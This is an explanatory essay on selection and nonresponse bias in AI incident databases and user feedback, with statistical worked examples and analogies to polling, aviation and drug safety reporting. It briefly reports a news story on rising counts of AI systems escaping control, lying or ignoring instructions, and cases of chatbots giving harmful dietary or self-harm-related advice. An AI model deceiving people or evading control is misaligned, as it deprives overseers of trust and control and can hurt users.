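# Nonresponse and selection bias in AI incident reports and user feedback

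## Why voluntary data can mislead

Nonresponse bias is the difference between a figure computed from the people who responded and the true figure for everyone, caused by differences between those who responded and those who did not. It is one kind of selection bias, which is error caused by how cases got into the data. Survey statisticians have worked on the problem since at least the 1930s. It matters for AI because much of what companies, researchers and regulators know about harm from deployed AI systems comes from people who chose to report it. This information comes in three main forms.

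An incident database is a public collection of reported harms or near-harms involving AI, which its editors build mostly from news stories. A harm enters only if somebody noticed it and told somebody else, and a writer or submitter thought it worth reporting. The database also doesn't count exposure, the amount of use in which a harm could have occurred, so it can't be used alone to calculate a harm rate.

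Opt-in telemetry is usage data that a product sends to its maker only after the user agrees. People usually make that choice once, before the conversations in question, so the choice can be linked to harm only through differences between the people or employers who agree and those who don't.

A thumbs rating is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down a user can give a chatbot's answer or conversation. Few users give one. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites feedback on 0.5% to 5% of interactions in deployed systems and describes dissatisfied users as over-represented among those who give it.

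With both incident reports and user feedback, someone decides whether an event is recorded. If that decision is unrelated to harm, the only problem is that there are fewer records. Otherwise the records are biased, and collecting more of them in the same way doesn't reduce the bias.

### The Literary Digest poll

The textbook case is the 1936 US presidential election poll by the *Literary Digest*, a weekly magazine that had correctly predicted the previous five presidential elections. The magazine mailed about ten million postcard ballots and got nearly 2.4 million back, a response rate of 24%. Most addresses came from telephone books and car registrations, and some came from club rosters, city directories and voter rolls. The magazine published its final count in *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936), describing the figures as "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". The count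 gave the Republican, Alfred Landon, 57% of the two-party vote, but President Franklin Roosevelt won 62.5% of it on election day and carried every state except Maine and Vermont.

George Gallup, whose new polling institute had done better, blamed the mailing list. During the Depression, people with telephones and cars were richer than average and leaned Republican. Textbooks still repeat that account. *Representation*, a section of the textbook Bit by Bit, uses the poll to illustrate what happens when a list leaves out part of the population.

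In 1976 the statistician Maurice Bryson called the story a myth and pointed to nonresponse instead, but he offered no data. Gallup's institute had collected the relevant data in May 1937, when it asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, reweighted those answers to match the known totals. Among people who owned a telephone or a car, 53.9% had favoured Roosevelt. If everyone on the mailing list had replied, the poll would have given Roosevelt 56.6% and named the right winner, but the actual replies gave him 42.9%. So of the total error of 19.6 percentage points, 5.9 came from the mailing list and 13.7 from nonresponse. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned the ballot, against about a fifth of Roosevelt's.

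The decimals overstate how precisely the split is known. In 1988, the political scientist Peverill Squire made a rough calculation from the same survey and got the opposite result, attributing 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse. Squire used the raw answers, in which 64% of those who had received a ballot claimed to have returned it. The true figure was 24%, so Lusinchi had good reason to reweight. But nobody knew how the nonrespondents had really divided, so Lusinchi had to guess, and gave them the same correction factors as the respondents. The analysis also depends on just 764 people, whom interviewers chose by quota and who were recalling a postcard from the previous autumn.

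Squire and Lusinchi agree that Roosevelt would have led the poll if everyone who was mailed a ballot had returned it. The magazine's own post-mortem supports this. In Chicago, Scranton and Allentown, the editors had mailed ballots to between a third and all of the registered voters. Voter registration lists include poor voters, but the results in these cities still matched the national ones. In Chicago, only one voter in five had replied, and most of the replies came from Republicans.

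In 1932, the Literary Digest's count showed the Republican ahead in Rhode Island and Massachusetts, but its editors overrode it, explaining that ballots had "failed to come back in adequate quantity from large bodies of Democratic voters". In 1936, the count again showed a Republican lead in both states. The editors remarked that the figures probably overstated Landon's support but let the call stand, and Roosevelt won both. The editors could suspect nonresponse bias, but they couldn't measure it from the ballots they had received.

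### Three errors that need different remedies

The dispute over the *Digest* poll was about two kinds of error that are easy to confuse. Voters on none of the magazine's lists were a coverage gap. They were never sent a card, so no reminder could have produced a reply. Voters who received a card and threw it away were nonrespondents. Measurement error is a third kind, in which a response arrives but is wrong. The poll had little of it, though 26 of the 764 people in Gallup's survey remembered changing their minds after mailing the ballot, which has much the same effect on a forecast.

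Coverage gaps, nonresponse and measurement error all occur in data about AI. If a company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer's telemetry has a coverage gap because it cannot include that use, even if the company would have agreed to share it. A user who declines the telemetry prompt is a nonrespondent. A user who gives a thumbs-up to confident but dangerous medical advice has responded, but the rating introduces measurement error. A more prominent rating button might reduce nonresponse, but it would not close the coverage gap and may collect more mistaken thumbs-ups.

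Survey researchers have seen that last trade-off. The US National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes work by Fricker and Tourangeau on two large American household surveys. For some variables, the people least likely to respond also gave the poorest answers when they did, skipping more questions and rounding more numbers. Pressing reluctant people to reply can therefore reduce nonresponse bias but make the answers less accurate.

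### The size of the bias

To quantify nonresponse bias, statisticians assign each member of the population a response propensity, which is the probability that this person or conversation yields a report, a rating or shared data. *Working with Response Probabilities* (Bethlehem, 2020) calls this the response probability and reserves "propensity" for the value an analyst predicts from known characteristics, but survey statisticians often use "propensity" for both. Analysts can't observe the underlying probability directly, only whether a response came.

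Write Y = 1 for a harmful conversation and Y = 0 for a harmless one. The mean of Y over all conversations is then the true harm rate. Write ρ for a conversation's response propensity. Conversations turn up among the responses in proportion to ρ, so the harm rate among responses is approximately

mean(ρY) / mean(ρ)

Subtracting the true rate, mean(Y), leaves the bias:

bias ≈ [mean(ρY) − mean(ρ) × mean(Y)] / mean(ρ) = Cov(ρ, Y) / mean(ρ)

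The covariance in the numerator is positive when harmful conversations are more likely than average to draw a response, negative when they are less likely, and zero when harm and response are unrelated. Bethlehem writes it as the correlation between propensity and outcome multiplied by the standard deviation of each. The bias is therefore zero if everyone has the same propensity, however low, or if propensities vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Bethlehem first gives the formula for random samples in which some people refuse, then shows that it also holds for surveys in which people select themselves, as they do with thumbs ratings.

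We can test this on the real numbers in Lusinchi's reconstruction. For a yes-or-no outcome, the covariance is the share of the population with that outcome multiplied by the difference between that group's propensity and the mean propensity. Roosevelt's supporters made up 56.6% of the mailing list and returned 18.0% of their ballots, compared with 23.8% for the whole list. The covariance is 0.566 × (0.180 − 0.238), or about −0.033. Dividing by the mean propensity, 0.238, gives a bias of about −14 percentage points, which matches Lusinchi's 13.7 after rounding.

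### Ten thousand conversations

Suppose a chatbot holds 10,000 conversations and 1,000 of them are harmful, so the true harm rate is 10%. Suppose also that every user who rates a harmful conversation gives a thumbs-down, and every user who rates a harmless one gives a thumbs-up. This assumption sets measurement error aside, as Morandi and Viswanathan also do in their simulations.

Users rate 1% of the 9,000 harmless conversations, which gives 90 thumbs-ups. If harm annoys users enough that they rate more often, they may rate 5% of the 1,000 harmful conversations, which gives 50 thumbs-downs. The company sees 50 thumbs-downs in 140 ratings and computes a harm rate of 36%.

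Now suppose that harm from the same chatbot tends to go unnoticed, or falls on someone other than the user, and that users rate only 0.2% of the harmful conversations. The company sees 2 complaints in 92 ratings, and the harm rate appears to be 2%.

| Share of harmful conversations rated | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up | Apparent harm rate | Mean propensity | Covariance | Bias from formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
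| 5% | 50 | 90 | 35.7% | 0.0140 | 0.0036 | +25.7 points |
| 1% | 10 | 90 | 10.0% | 0.0100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 90 | 2.2% | 0.0092 | −0.00072 | −7.8 points |

In the 5% case, the mean propensity is 140/10,000, or 0.014. The mean of ρY is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005, because harmless conversations contribute nothing. The covariance is 0.005 − 0.014 × 0.1 = 0.0036. Dividing it by the mean propensity gives 0.257, and adding the true 10% gives back 35.7%. In the 0.2% case, the mean propensity is 0.0092, so the covariance is 0.0002 − 0.0092 × 0.1 = −0.00072. Dividing by 0.0092 gives −0.078, and adding the true 10% gives 2.2%.

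With two groups and truthful ratings, the odds of harm among the ratings equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two propensities. The true odds are 1 to 9, so if users rate harmful conversations five times as often as harmless ones, the odds among ratings become 5 to 9, or 50 to 90. The result depends on the ratio of the propensities, not their size. If users rated 10% of harmless and 50% of harmful conversations, the company would hold ten times as many ratings and would still compute 36%. The effective sample size, meaning the number of randomly chosen conversations that would give an equally accurate estimate, can therefore be very small even when the company receives many ratings.

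A factor of five is plausible. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system in which 34% of the feedback was positive, while a corrected estimate put true quality at 83%. Applied in reverse, the shortcut implies that users of that system were about nine and a half times as likely to rate a bad interaction as a good one. Because the 83% is an estimate, this ratio only illustrates how large the bias might be.

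The company in the example cannot tell from its ratings alone which row of the table applies. Fifty complaints in 140 ratings are equally consistent with a true harm rate of 10% and a propensity ratio of five, or with a true rate of 36% and a ratio of one.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

A company might be able to correct for bias in user ratings by using what it knows about every conversation, rated or not, which may include the topic, the length and the user's country. Whether this information is enough depends on a distinction that goes back to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*. Before Rubin, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts commonly assumed that data went missing entirely by chance. Rubin worked out the weakest general conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps, and these are less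 strict than the earlier assumption.

The central condition is that values are missing at random, meaning that whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself once known characteristics are taken into account. The name confuses people because response rates may still differ enormously between groups, as long as characteristics the analyst has recorded explain the differences.

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 conversations are medical, and 800 of these are harmful, compared with 200 of the other 8,000. Users rate 5% of medical conversations and 1% of the rest, and within each topic they are equally likely to rate harmful and harmless conversations. The company then receives 180 ratings, 42 of them complaints, so the harm rate appears to be 23%. It can remove this bias by computing the rate separately for each topic (40% and 2.5%) and weighting each rate by the topic's true share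 of use, which gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%, the true rate.

Ratings are missing not at random if harm itself makes people more or less likely to leave one, even among conversations that match on all recorded data. Reweighting by topic then doesn't remove all the bias, because people who were harmed are still over- or underrepresented among the raters within each topic.

The National Research Council describes a 2005 American survey on adult education in which women responded at a higher rate than men, and weighting by sex removed the problem. It also describes surveys of volunteering, which people who volunteer answer at higher rates than people who do not. This difference persists within demographic groups, so the usual adjustments cannot correct for it. As response rates fell over the years, volunteers probably became increasingly over-represented, which may explain why measured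 volunteering did not decline as other measures of social capital did.

The *Digest* falls somewhere between the two. Its ballot also asked how people had voted in 1932. In a 2017 article, excerpted at length in the blog post *The Xbox before its time* (2021), Sharon Lohr and J. Michael Brick found that weighting the replies by 1932 vote, with arithmetic available at the time, would have projected a Roosevelt victory in the electoral college. A very large bias remained because past vote accounted for only part of the difference between those who replied and everyone else. The cards recorded no other characteristic that could have accounted for the rest.

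Statisticians have used Rubin's phrase "missing at random" in different ways. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of missing data that actually occurred, whereas most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Several of those authors cited Rubin for the stronger version. An analyst who wants estimates to approach the right answer as data accumulate needs the stronger version.

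Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translate this version into causal terms in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, arguing that practitioners find statements about abstract independence hard to judge. In the simple case of a single incomplete variable, such as harm that the company learns of only through a rating, the condition is that no causal route connects harm with the decision to rate, except through characteristics the analyst has recorded and adjusted for. This condition can fail if harm directly prompts users to rate, or if some unrecorded trait influences both, as when expert users ask riskier questions and are also quicker to complain.

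The ratings alone can't show whether the condition holds, because testing it would require the missing values. An analyst has to argue for it from knowledge of how people behave. Most adjustment methods still rely on it. In *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse*, Sverchkov, of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, notes that the assumption is not valid in many practical situations, because response often depends on the outcome even after adjustment.

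### Low response rates

Response rate alone is not a reliable way to judge a data source. The record of actual surveys does not support dismissing a feedback system because only 1% of its users respond, or trusting a survey because 60% of people answered it.

Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, pooled 59 methodological studies designed to estimate nonresponse bias. Such studies need information about people who did not answer. Some matched the sample to administrative records, some used information from the sampling list or a screening interview, and others went back to the nonrespondents or measured people's intention to respond. The National Research Council reports that, across the studies, the nonresponse rate had very little correlation with the size of the bias.

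In one case from the council's review, the Pew Research Center compared a quick survey with a 25% response rate against a slower, more rigorous one with a 50% response rate. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven. In another case, Belgium's health interview survey had a 61.4% response rate, higher than either Pew survey, but its estimate of poor health was 19% lower than that of the national census, which had a 96.5% response rate.

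Mean propensity is the denominator of the formula, so Bethlehem concludes that low response rates will lead to large biases. This conclusion assumes that the covariance stays the same as the mean falls. If everyone becomes half as likely to respond, the covariance also halves and the bias doesn't change. In the 10,000 conversations, a 1% response rate with equal propensities gives exactly the right harm rate of 10%. If users instead rated every harmful conversation and half of the harmless ones, the response rate would be 55%, but the apparent harm rate would be 18%.

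A low response rate raises the maximum possible bias. Bethlehem derives this maximum for a given mean response propensity, mean(ρ), as the standard deviation of the outcome times √(1/mean(ρ) − 1). At a 60% response rate, that is about 0.8 standard deviations. For a Dutch web survey that 170,000 of 12.8 million adults chose to fill in, it is 8.6 standard deviations. In the 5% case above, with 140 ratings from 10,000 conversations, the maximum is roughly 250 percentage points. The formula adds no constraint in that case, because a true rate of 10% cannot be overstated by more than 90 points.

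Groves and Peytcheva's result therefore offers only limited reassurance about AI feedback. In the surveys they studied, researchers set out to question a defined group of people and had some way of learning about those who didn't respond. A thumbs button has a far lower response rate, and people often press it because of the thing the analyst wants to measure.

### Five views on what to do

Researchers and regulators could respond in five ways. They could use voluntary reports only to discover that a failure can happen, and never to estimate how often it does, since a single true report is informative regardless of the propensity to report. They could track trends without estimating the actual rate, assuming that the bias stays roughly constant over time. They could correct the feedback with a statistical model of who responds. They could review randomly selected conversations instead, which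 gives every conversation the same chance of selection and makes the covariance zero. Or governments could make reporting compulsory, to bring the propensity to report serious harms as close to 1 as enforcement allows.

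## The case for using reports to find failures, not count them

One reliable report is enough to show that a failure can happen. After a chatbot on a helpline for people with eating disorders advised them to diet, anyone building a similar service knew to test for that, even without knowing how many users had complained or how they differed from those who hadn't. On this view, a collection of incident reports is a catalogue of known faults. It can help developers avoid repeating a failure even if it isn't representative of AI failures in general.

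Biased reporting can ruin an estimate of how often a harm happens, but it interferes much less with discovering that the harm exists. Suppose each occurrence of a failure has probability ρ of producing a report that reaches a database, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report after N occurrences is 1 − (1 − ρ)^N. If ρ is one in a thousand and the failure occurs 5,000 times, that chance is 99.3%. If people are five times as likely to report, it rises only slightly, to almost exactly 100%, although the same fivefold difference badly distorted the harm rate in the example of the 10,000 conversations.

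Aviation has long used voluntary reports this way. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of things that went wrong from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, and removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. NASA warns users of the data not to infer how common a problem is from the number of reports about it, because people choose whether to report. The waiver also biases the reports, since a pilot who may have broken a rule has more reason to file than one who saw something odd. NASA accepts the count as a minimum for the number of events, but considers the system's real value to be the narratives, in which people explain what happened and why.

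Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, took aviation as the model in his 2021 paper *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) makes the case at more length and gives the database's goal as "reducing the likelihood that similar incidents recur". It also cites the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, a shared catalogue that gives each software flaw one identifier. A company can look up a flaw there and check its own software without knowing how many attackers have exploited it. The database's editors have proposed something similar for AI. A new case would be recorded as a "variant" of a known incident if it involved the same system, the same cause and a similar harm. The database's checklist feature also lets developers look up past incidents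 by what a system was for, how it worked and how it failed.

Paeth and colleagues concede that editors often don't know which version of a model was involved, how many people it harmed or even whether it caused the harm. They say similar uncertainty hasn't stopped aviation or cybersecurity from collecting reports. But the aviation system has first-hand accounts from trained people, while AI databases mostly have news stories. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept the criticism that these stories contain too little technical detail to help developers avoid the same mistakes.

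Researchers can learn a lot from a single incident. A 2022 study of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian identified 24 separate sources of risk. The researcher could draw on published investigations by transport regulators, which most AI incidents never get. In 2023, partly to fill this gap, the database's editors began tagging official responses from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 reports tagged by March 2025 and found that 97% didn't meet the database's own definition of a response. In the few genuine responses, companies promised to learn from the failure but gave almost no details. If the purpose of reports is to find failures rather than count them, thin descriptions are a more serious weakness than an unrepresentative sample.

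### How the databases are built

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Human editors decide whether it describes "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" involving an AI system, and they group reports of the same event under one incident number. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents, each with 1 to 58 reports. It held 1,460 when *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) described how it works. By mid-September 2026 its front page showed incident number 1697.

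Few people submit reports. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors, and the other 934 came from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Richards and colleagues found that most named contributors submit a single report while a handful submit hundreds, and that the most prolific are current or former editors. Most contributors send in incidents they happen to read about in an article rather than searching for them.

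When an editor searches for incidents, the results show up as a cluster. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes running concentrated searches of Balkan and southeastern European news between February and April 2026 for incidents the database had missed. The next roundup by Atherton (2026) covers 148 new incident numbers, including a batch from Kosovo. Two of the five newest entries on the front page in mid-September concerned police officers who used Flock Safety licence-plate readers to track their partners, and one of those news stories dated from October 2022. Searching like this is a good way to find failures, but a jump in entries from one country or about one product may only show where an editor looked.

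The other large collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. It is almost entirely automatic. According to OECD staff, it scans 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a commercial news service, Event Registry, groups articles into events and the monitor retrieves those tagged with AI-related concepts. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem unrelated to harm. A larger one, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents (in which AI led to harm), hazards (in which it plausibly could) and unrelated events.

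This makes the monitor much bigger. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, and by mid-September 2026 the OECD site listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards combined. The newest item then was a warning by China's minister of state security about AI and national security.

The monitor also contains many duplicates. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears a week after the first reports can be recorded as a separate incident. Some entries are trend stories or general accounts of a danger. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained.

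### Six ways to lose a harm

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass through to reach a public database. The examples in the table are invented, though the medical one resembles a real Australian case that reached the AI Incident Database.

| Filter | What has to happen | A harm lost at this filter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody can notice the harm | A hiring model ranks a strong applicant last, and the applicant gets an ordinary rejection letter |
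| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | A patient finds a false drug history in her notes and assumes the doctor misheard, but an AI note-taker made it up |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | A companion chatbot encourages a teenager to skip meals, and she deletes the conversation |
| Disclosure | The record reaches somebody who reports it | An accountant secretly uses a chatbot, finds that it has misstated a client's tax, and keeps quiet |
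| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local newspaper in Kosovo covers a deepfake scam, and no contributor reads Albanian |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Translators' fees fall year after year as clients switch to AI, but there is no single event to enter |

Several of these losses are coverage gaps. For example, the rejected applicant never learned of the harm, so a promise of confidentiality like the one NASA gives pilots would not produce a report. The accountant is closer to a nonrespondent and might report if given that promise.

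The effects of the filters multiply. If a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of passing each of six filters, 53% of cases reach the database. If a subtle harm has a 50% chance at each, 1.6% of cases reach it. If the two harms were equally common in the world, the dramatic one would then appear 34 times as often in the database.

Mengesha and colleagues expect harms to be most likely to be reported when they are sudden, novel, obviously caused by AI and suffered by articulate English speakers with resources. As an example of a harm unlikely to be reported, they describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No one person can afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

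### Who and what is missing

Harms that build up slowly are hard to record in an incident database, even when they are well known. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues can't say exactly when the incident began or ended, or whether each family's case should be a separate incident. The database has a single entry for the scandal, so a simple count gives it the same weight as one offensive chatbot reply.

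In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar British-run collection. They note that both define an incident as a single event, so gradual harms such as a loss of critical thinking are unlikely to appear. They also expect the databases to miss much of the AI use that people hide at work or in universities.

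Children's experiences reach the databases only through adults. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Every account came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform.

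The largest group of harms in that collection, 447 incidents or about a third, involved sexualised images or sexual exploitation. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that these harms outweigh emotional dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion, which develop in private and seldom produce an event anyone could report. A conversation can foster dependence over weeks without any single reply breaking a rule. The collection does show that certain failures happen to children, including some that tests of a model's answers would miss because the harmed child never used the system.

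Most of the sources are in English, and a reporter's country and politics affect which harms become news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify the harms described in 12,385 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles, 28.9% of Indian ones and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Some of that difference may arise because AI causes different harms in different countries.

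The American comparison is harder to explain that way, because outlets there were covering the same country. Discrimination and toxic content featured in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% from left-wing ones. The subject often differed, with right-wing outlets writing about chatbots biased against conservatives and left-wing outlets about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour. Developers could test for both kinds of failure, and a catalogue needs both, but the proportions are a poor guide to how often either happens. The sample also has its own selection problem, since Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, largely because of paywalls and dead links.

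### Finding signals without a denominator

Drug regulators also work from voluntary reports, in which doctors and patients describe suspected side effects. The regulator doesn't know how many reactions went unreported and often has only a rough idea of how many people took the drug. Analysts can't calculate a reliable rate from these reports, so they check whether a particular harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, compared with reports about all other drugs. One common measure is the reporting odds ratio, which the European Medicines Agency uses to screen its database.

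The same calculation would work for AI. Take 500 invented reports about chatbots:

| | Dangerous medical advice | Any other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 70 |
| All other chatbots | 20 | 380 |

Among reports about chatbot A, the odds that a report concerns medical advice are 30/70, or 0.43. For the other chatbots, they are 20/380, or 0.053. The reporting odds ratio is one divided by the other:

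(30 × 380) / (70 × 20) ≈ 8.1

To allow for chance, analysts work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is √(1/30 + 1/70 + 1/20 + 1/380), or 0.32. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is then about 4.4 to 15.1. A typical rule flags a combination if the lower end is above 1 and there are at least a few reports. The flag is a reason to read the 30 reports closely, but it doesn't mean that chatbot A is eight times as dangerous.

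The ratio is useful because some biases cancel. Each cell is the product of how much people use the product, how often the harm occurs per use, and how likely people are to report it. Use of chatbot A affects both cells in its row equally, so it cancels, and the ratio can be calculated without usage data. Differences in how likely people are to report also cancel if they apply to every harm from one product or to one harm across all products, but not if they apply only to one harm from one product.

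| What changes | Chatbot A: medical, other | Other chatbots: medical, other | Reporting odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30, 70 | 20, 380 | 8.1 |
| Users of A report every harm twice as readily | 60, 140 | 20, 380 | 8.1 |
| All users report medical advice twice as readily | 60, 70 | 40, 380 | 8.1 |
| Publicity triples reports of medical advice from A alone | 90, 70 | 20, 380 | 24.4 |
| Publicity about a rival adds 180 reports of its medical advice | 30, 70 | 200, 380 | 0.8 |

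Publicity can therefore create a signal or hide one. If news coverage made users of chatbot A about eight times as likely to report bad medical advice, that alone would produce the original ratio of 8.1, even with no real difference in safety. In the last row, chatbot A's signal disappears because of a scandal at another company, although nothing about chatbot A has changed.

The ratio also describes a product's mix of harms, not its overall safety. If the makers of chatbot A fixed half of its other faults, the 70 would fall to 35 and the ratio would double to 16.3, even though its medical advice was no worse. A chatbot that caused every kind of harm at twice the usual rate would still have a ratio of 1.

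AI incident databases reflect the attention that particular products and harms receive. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes and seven about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. They noted that a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports in the ShotSpotter category. An odds ratio calculated from such entries would partly measure the editors' interests. Duplicates would distort it too, since 77 entries can describe just three cases. The method could still suggest what to read first, but an analyst would have to merge duplicates and check for publicity before trusting a high ratio.

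### What drug reporting misses

Even in medicine, which has established reporting systems and trained reporters, most adverse drug reactions never reach the regulator. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with a fuller count of reactions. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some settings, but in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median share unreported was still 85%.

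If 6% of reactions are reported, 50 cases of a reaction give a 95% chance that the regulator receives at least one report, so drug agencies can still discover side effects. But in the middle half of the studies, the reporting rate ranged from 2% to 18%. Two equally common reactions with reporting rates at the ends of that range would differ ninefold in the number of reports.

A later review by Elena Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2009), looked at why health professionals don't report. A frequent reason was the belief that only severe reactions need reporting. Another was that one doctor's case could add nothing to medical knowledge, although the reporting system relies on the principle that it can.

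### People count anyway

Warnings haven't stopped people from using incident databases to measure harm. In TIME, Booth (2026) wrote that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, and cited a 50% year-on-year rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) run a tracker that uses a language model to classify entries from the AI Incident Database. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page cautions that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable and that trends are only "indicative". Yet MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the *World Disasters Report* and TIME have used the tracker's output to report trends. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reporting bias may hide how common harms are, but still report the "prevalence" of each harm in their 499 incidents.

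Defenders of the catalogue can reply that this is a fault in how people use it, and that better labelling would help. An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, presents its results as shares of media coverage, which is what the monitor measures. Editors can also follow NASA and present the count as a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues use incident counts as a lower bound and estimate trends mainly from other data. They argue that AI harms are so under-reported that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum.

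Even with better labels, people still have a reason to count. A developer with 1,700 past incidents to consider can't guard against all of them equally, and an obvious way to choose is by how often each failure happens. The catalogue can't provide that frequency, but it can provide evidence of severity. One case may show that a failure can kill someone, and a developer can reasonably start there. Many failures are individually minor, though, and severity alone doesn't settle which of those to address first, so the developer needs another source for how often they happen.

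A harder objection is that a failure nobody reports is never found. The earlier estimate of discovery depends on each occurrence having an independent chance of producing a report. If a subtle harm has a 1.6% chance of passing all six filters, 300 occurrences would give a 99% chance of at least one report. But a rare failure that happens once would still have only a 1.6% chance, however catastrophic it was. Repetition also doesn't help if the same obstacle blocks every report. For example, if no rejected applicant can see how a hiring model ranked them, ρ is zero for all of them, however many there are.

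Editors can reduce the effect of the capture filter, as the Balkan searches show, but they can't find a harm that left no public record. For harms too private or diffuse for anyone to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. A developer who finds several failures of a similar product in the database has learned something useful, but finding none is very little evidence that the product is safe.

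## The case for reading trends in incident reports

A database that misses most harms could still show whether they are becoming more common. If editors record one harm in a hundred each year and the number of entries doubles from one year to the next, the number of harms has doubled too. Readers can draw this conclusion without knowing what the share is, as long as it hasn't changed.

People already read incident counts as trends. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, includes among its chapter highlights a rise in AI Incident Database entries from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The same chapter cautions that the database's coverage is skewed. In August 2026 the OECD's monitor added an entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), about a news story on a rise in a different monitor's count. That monitor had counted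 more than 300 reports in July of AI systems escaping control, lying or ignoring instructions, nearly double June's figure.

### What cancels and what doesn't

The number of reports is the reporting share multiplied by the number of harms, and the number of harms is the harm rate multiplied by exposure. Write R for reports, s for the reporting share, h for harms per use and E for exposure:

R = s × h × E

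Comparing year 2 with year 1 gives

R₂/R₁ = (s₂/s₁) × (h₂/h₁) × (E₂/E₁)

If the reporting share is the same in both years, the first ratio is 1 and drops out, whether the share is 50% or 0.01%. But the other two ratios remain. The database's rise from 233 to 362 is a ratio of 1.55, and very different histories could produce it:

| Possible history | Reporting share | Harm per use | Exposure | Reports |
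|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only use grew | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.55 | × 1.55 |
| Journalists covered AI more | × 1.55 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.55 |
| Use tripled and AI became safer | × 1 | × 0.52 | × 3 | × 1.55 |
| Use tripled and journalists lost interest | × 0.5 | × 1.04 | × 3 | × 1.55 |

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls the lack of a known denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Self-driving cars are the exception, because companies and regulators know how many miles the cars have driven. For AI in hospitals, it isn't clear what to count. The denominator could be every model output, every decision a clinician makes in response to one, or every patient visit that involves AI, and each would give a different rate for the same harms.

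Dividing reports by exposure removes the third ratio, but the result is still the harm rate multiplied by the reporting share. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes an index of incidents that falls relative to usage. It also warns that individual incidents may attract less media coverage as AI becomes routine. If so, part of the fall could come from reporters losing interest rather than from AI becoming safer, and the index would look the same in either case.

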